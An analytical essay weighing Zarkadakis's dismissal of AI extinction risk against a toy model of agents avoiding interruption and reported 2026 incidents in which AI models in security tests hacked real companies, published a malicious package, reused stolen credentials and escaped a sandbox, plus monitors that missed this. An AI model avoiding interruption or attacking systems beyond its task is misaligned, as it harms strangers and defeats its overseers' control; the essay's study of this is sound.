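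Orseau and Armstrong give a small example of how a machine can come to resist interruption just by adding up its rewards. The machine can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.9 at every step, or move to a second place where the reward is 1 per step but people may interrupt it. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. Moving would be worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. A machine that includes interruptions in its calculations therefore avoids the place where people can interrupt it.

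They argued that designers can build a machine that leaves interruptions out of its calculations, and offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result supports Zarkadakis's view, but it applies to machines whose designers chose the right kind of learning. It offers no assurance about a system that learns in some other way and takes its own shutdown into account when it plans.

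### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

Zarkadakis's premise about access was hard to test in 2016, when few AI systems could do much outside a game or a laboratory. By 2026 companies were testing models that could break into computer networks. In these tests, the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve hidden information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that versions of its model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

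In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. In August Anthropic found that an early Opus 4.6 model had also broken into outside systems that January.

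These cases weaken Zarkadakis's premise about access. He assumed that a machine would "somehow" have to gain entry to important systems, as if this were the difficult part. Here people left access open by mistake, and in the three incidents of the first report the models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The problem can also arise without such a mistake. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

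His condition that the machine act "without hindrance" held up better, though not well. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusion. But PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, and Mythos 5 had struggled to open an account there because it lacked a phone number.

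At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend). It changed its view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* identified two faults in the models themselves. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on (biased reasoning), and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task (recklessness). Investigators reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

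This kind of recklessness resembles the carbon dioxide machine on a very small scale. The models pursued their task without giving enough weight to the damage to strangers. The incidents show that a capable system can get unintended access and use it harmfully while pursuing an ordinary task, but they are a long way from extinction. No model came near weapons or control of infrastructure. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, in exercises that instructed them to attack something.

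Much of what happened next supports Zarkadakis. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, found the first three incidents within two days, stopped its cybersecurity tests and published an account a week later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside partners must now check that a test environment is sealed before they begin, and tell the model plainly what it may not touch. Ross McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that the lesson was mainly about containment, and that security practices three decades old still determine the outcome.

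In a test similar to the Comet test, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, to see what such training does. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, more severely than Anthropic's released models did. This suggests that flawed training exercises are one cause of such behaviour, and engineers can look for and fix them. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models.

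Thirty per cent is still a poor figure for a safety test, and Anthropic was cautious about how far the simulations apply to the real world. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. An engineer inspecting a fuselage for cracks does not face this problem. Anthropic could investigate and make repairs because the damage was limited and none of the models tried to stop it.

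## The benefits he expected and what he recommended

Zarkadakis wanted engineers to make AI safe because he expected a great deal from it. Penguin and Simon & Schuster, which sell the British and American editions of *In Our Own Image*, both summarize its forecast as saying that we are "on the brink of a fourth industrial revolution". By the usual count, steam drove the first revolution, electricity and mass production the second, and computers the third. Zarkadakis later wrote on his blog, in a passage that *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations* (2020) reproduces, that machines took over manual work in the eighteenth century and would now take over intellectual work.

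He seems to have been vaguer about what people would do with such machines. Watershed's *Will Artificial Intelligence Save or Destroy Us?* (2015), the notice for a talk he gave that May, asks whether AI and big data together could "help transform civilisation for the better", but names no disease, industry or public service. The book's largest promise concerns cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by comparing results with a goal, as a thermostat does. Fayter quotes Zarkadakis as writing that it could ultimately "show us how to govern the evolution of life and the universe". According to the New York Journal of Books critic, the book also claims that thinking machines will be more moral than people, but doesn't define morality. This claim needed an argument, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine good.

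Fayter reports that in the book, Zarkadakis thought AI might turn out to be our saviour but also saw reasons to mistrust governments and corporations that use it against citizens.

Even if he was right about a fourth industrial revolution, the economic gains from AI could take decades, as they did with electric motors. American factories began installing the motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came mainly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them.

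### Post-humanism and trans-humanism

Zarkadakis expected AI to change people as well as the economy. His prediction that "post-humanism will have morphed into trans-humanism" reverses the order in which transhumanists usually put the two words, since for them a transhuman is someone on the way to becoming posthuman. He probably meant "posthumanism" as it is used in literary and cultural studies, where it means the view that no sharp line separates humans from animals and machines, and that humans have no special place above them. On that reading, he was predicting that a theory about what people are would turn into a programme for altering them. Someone who sees no firm line between a person and a device has less reason to refuse a brain implant.

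It is less clear that he welcomed this. The excitement Kirkus noticed was about the history of computing and research on the brain. According to Fayter, Zarkadakis argues in the sixth chapter that we are already becoming cyborgs, and that we could create "digital gods" of "infinite wisdom" but would lose our humanity by merging with them. In the epilogue he asks whether AI will create a utopia, and whether we will become more human, post-human or more machine-like, or be replaced by something else. Fayter reports no answers to these questions.

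Choosing whether to merge with machines would be hard, because people who refuse may fall behind the machines and people who agree may lose what they wanted to preserve. Musk has since favored merging. He co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly so that humans could keep up with AI.

The epilogue's last possibility, that something else replaces us, is close to what Hawking had described to the BBC. The book leaves open whether this will happen. The HuffPost article gives no sign that Zarkadakis had ever taken the idea seriously.

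### Where he thought the fear came from

In the book, fear of artificial beings is part of a very old attachment to them. Both publishers describe a "love-hate" relationship and a fascination "hardwired into the human psyche". Zarkadakis had already written about the love in an essay for Aeon magazine. According to TheJournal.ie (2014), he argued there that the real force behind the quest for human-like AI is erotic, not scientific.

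The HuffPost article describes a much more recent change. Zarkadakis wrote that people at the beginning of the twentieth century saw technology as a liberator. The capitalist West and the communist Soviet Union both imagined a future of plenty in which machines would serve humanity and help it spread to other planets. By the 1990s, expectations had turned pessimistic, and films showed humanity losing to its own creations. In his view, Musk and Hawking had "lent voice to the internal anxieties that we all have about the future".

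The two accounts complement each other reasonably well. A recent loss of confidence might explain why the alarm spread in 2014, which an ancient and permanent ambivalence can't.

The history behind them is weaker. In *Ancient Automatons, Modern Worries*, Foreman argues that people have experimented with automatons for centuries but only modern people have worried about the consequences, and that the Greeks saw nothing to fear. If so, the fear is much more recent than Zarkadakis supposed. But Foreman overstates the case, because in Greek myth Hephaestus built helpful golden servants and also made Pandora out of clay, and she released the world's evils.

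The article's dates are doubtful too. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots exterminate humanity, premiered in 1921, when people were supposedly still hopeful. *The Terminator*, one of Zarkadakis's own examples, came out in 1984. The balance between hope and dread may well have shifted later in the century, but he offered no survey or count of films to show it.

Paul Atkinson, a design historian (not the think-tank president), reached a similar diagnosis in *The Robots Are Coming*. He found 34 significant articles about AI in The Guardian and The Observer over 18 months, and proposed changing how people talk about technological progress so that they would see it more as an opportunity than a threat. His count shows that the newspapers wrote about AI a great deal, but they may have had good reason to.

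Even if Zarkadakis was right about all the history, that would not show that the fear is mistaken. His own list of what fills the dystopian future includes income inequality and global warming as well as zombies and killer robots, and global warming is real even though film-makers have used it to frighten audiences.

The origin of a belief counts against it when people have no other reason to hold it. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* should perhaps fear it less after reading Zarkadakis. But Bostrom gives an argument, and a critic has to show that one of its premises is false or that its conclusion doesn't follow. By the same standard, nobody should reject Zarkadakis's hopes for AI just because *Forbidden Planet* impressed him as a child.

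According to Fayter, Zarkadakis criticized the futurist Ray Kurzweil's belief in a singularity after about 2045 as "quasi-religious", which invites readers to doubt the singularity itself. The philosopher Stephen Cave, who had praised the book in the Financial Times, once doubted it for a similar reason. In *AI vs IQ*, he recalls having been sceptical largely because of the "quasi-religious awe" around the idea. The description may suit some believers well, but it is not evidence about what machines will be able to do.

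Falk, in *Artificial Stupidity*, avoids the mistake. Like Zarkadakis, he traces the fear that AI will escape human control to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, but he accepts that superintelligence is "certainly a possibility". He objects that the fear distracts the public from a more imminent problem, which he calls artificial stupidity. A literary history can support this argument about priorities without proving that the danger is imaginary.

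### What he recommended in 2016

Zarkadakis ended the article by advising people to resist the alarmists and "reclaim the future" as something they can shape, instead of something that will happen against their will. He also said they should ensure that AI is safe and used for good purposes.

He didn't say who should do any of this. He proposed no law, regulator, budget or research programme, and the only practical guidance he pointed to was a "recent paper" on safety engineering, which he didn't name. A short polemic can't contain a full policy, but Musk was more specific even in a spoken reply at MIT, where he called for regulatory oversight.

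According to Fayter, Zarkadakis also reads the story of Adam and Eve as a warning about giving free will to something one has made, and thinks that the makers of AI should not repeat God's error. His remedy is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules built into robots that forbid them to harm people. This is a weak safety plan, because many of Asimov's stories are about robots that follow the laws and still cause trouble. An engineer would also have to define "harm" for the machine, which the owners of the carbon dioxide machine failed to do.

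Safety researchers had already asked for something more definite. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter on AI. The letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and put the aim plainly: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document accompanied it and set out research priorities, including the effect of automation on jobs and the question of who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. It divided the technical work into four parts, which the carbon dioxide machine illustrates well:

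- Verification asks whether a system meets its specification. The machine would pass, because its owners specified less carbon dioxide and got it.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets its specification might still do something unwanted. Here the machine fails.
- Security concerns deliberate tampering by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it has started to go wrong.

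Hawking and Musk both signed the letter, and Musk gave the institute $10 million that month for research of this kind. They had therefore publicly supported AI safety more than a year before Zarkadakis told his readers to resist the two men and make AI safe.

The letter was not alarmist either. It suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and it mentioned only avoiding "potential pitfalls", not extinction. Foreman nonetheless describes it as a warning of great risks to our safety. Zarkadakis may have known the two men's views mainly through headlines like that.

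Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, is more suspicious of the people behind such appeals. He describes the AI safety movement as largely a circle of science popularizers and wealthy industrialists, and thinks it is a mistake to believe it "emerged organically" among worried engineers. He grants that AI researchers also take part. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the 2015 letter and helped write the research priorities, so Zarkadakis could not have dismissed the letter as the work of outsiders.

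The remaining disagreement is mostly about tone. Zarkadakis thought that alarm makes people passive, as if the future were already settled. It can, but people who give warnings normally assume that it is still possible to change course. Musk's gift also suggests that alarm can lead people to fund the engineering Zarkadakis wanted.

### *Cyber Republic*

Zarkadakis was much more specific four years later in *Cyber Republic*, which MIT Press published in September 2020, according to Penguin Random House. Its chapters include "A world without work" and "Machines at the helm". The danger in this book is political and economic. Penguin summarizes it as a contest over automation "in which capital wins and labor loses". Zarkadakis also feared that governments would use AI for surveillance and central planning, as he thought China's already did.

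He wanted countries to embrace automation, provided that they spread the wealth it creates. For political decisions, he proposed citizen assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. He helped run one on brain science for the European Union in 2006 and called the experience his "Pauline conversion", according to Cosmic Log's *How technology can keep democracy from dying* (2020). Members of an assembly need expert knowledge, and he thought question-answering machines such as IBM's Watson could help supply it while people still made the decisions.

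He proposed property rights for data, along with data trusts that would manage people's data on their behalf and charge companies for using it. Asked whether an individual's data is worth enough to matter, he pointed out that American Airlines had offered its loyalty programme, "a database", as collateral for a $5.5 billion loan. The airline valued the programme at between $19.5 billion and $31.5 billion. But that value doesn't lie in the data alone, because airlines make much of their loyalty income by selling miles to banks that issue credit cards. Even the higher figure, shared among 100 million members, would come to a single payment of $315 each.

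*A bold vision* welcomed the citizen assemblies and the shared management of data, but regretted that Zarkadakis had made them part of a confrontation with China. It cited Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of surveillance by technology companies, who had warned of similar tendencies in the West.

One of his proposals was to return AI to its origins in cybernetics, with less autonomy and a closer connection to what people are trying to achieve. A machine built this way to reduce carbon dioxide would propose closing one power station, wait for people to respond, and adjust its next proposal. Its owners would have many chances to notice that it had left human survival out of its calculations. This is a better safeguard against accidental extinction than anything in the article, because it removes the machine's freedom to act "without hindrance" instead of assuming that it would never have that freedom.

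Making a machine wait for people also slows it down, and a company whose competitors remove the people will want to do the same. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents worked on their own for ten hours or more at a time, which is the opposite of what he recommended.

*Cyber Republic* does not show that he had changed his mind about existential risk. His published list of its main propositions doesn't mention extinction, and he could have wanted machines to be less autonomous for the sake of democracy and still thought the accident improbable. But his mood had darkened. In 2016 he complained that films made the future look like a nightmare, and in the Cosmic Log interview he said "we are living actually in a nightmare right now". He blamed this partly on governments that had not involved the public in their decisions, not on machines.

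### His later work and statements

He then tried to build part of what he had proposed. By September 2022 he was describing himself as chief executive of Voxiberate, in *Using AI and cryptoeconomics to facilitate citizen deliberations at scale* (Zarkadakis, 2022). Citizen assemblies are expensive because somebody has to select a representative sample of people, teach them about the subject and guide their discussion. Lido Nation's *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy* presents Voxiberate as a software platform that does all this quickly.

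Later research gives the general idea some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* examines a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024 to help people who disagree find common ground. Participants write their opinions, a language model drafts statements the whole group might accept, and the model revises the leading draft after participants criticize it. In experiments in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators more often than not. The essay concludes that the method could widen participation and make mediation fairer, but still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances.

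Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the most important near-term investments are in democratic institutions, not in more capable AI. It recommends certified standards, protection for minority voices, trained staff, and public software that doesn't depend on private vendors. This is closer to Zarkadakis's position in 2020 than to his position in 2016, when he left the whole matter to engineers.

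In August 2024 he returned to the older questions on a podcast, The B-Word (2024), including whether machines can become conscious and whether we should worry about it. According to getAbstract's summary of the episode, he believes that whether AI leads to a dystopia or a utopia depends entirely on the stories people tell about it. Stories do influence what people build and fund, but "entirely" is too strong, since a machine with a badly specified goal would be dangerous whatever its owners believed about it. The summary also includes, as a question to reflect on, whether it is safe to trust AI systems as they rapidly grow. It does not mention him repeating or retracting his 2016 verdict on extinction, and the interview took place two years before the incidents that put his premise about access in doubt.
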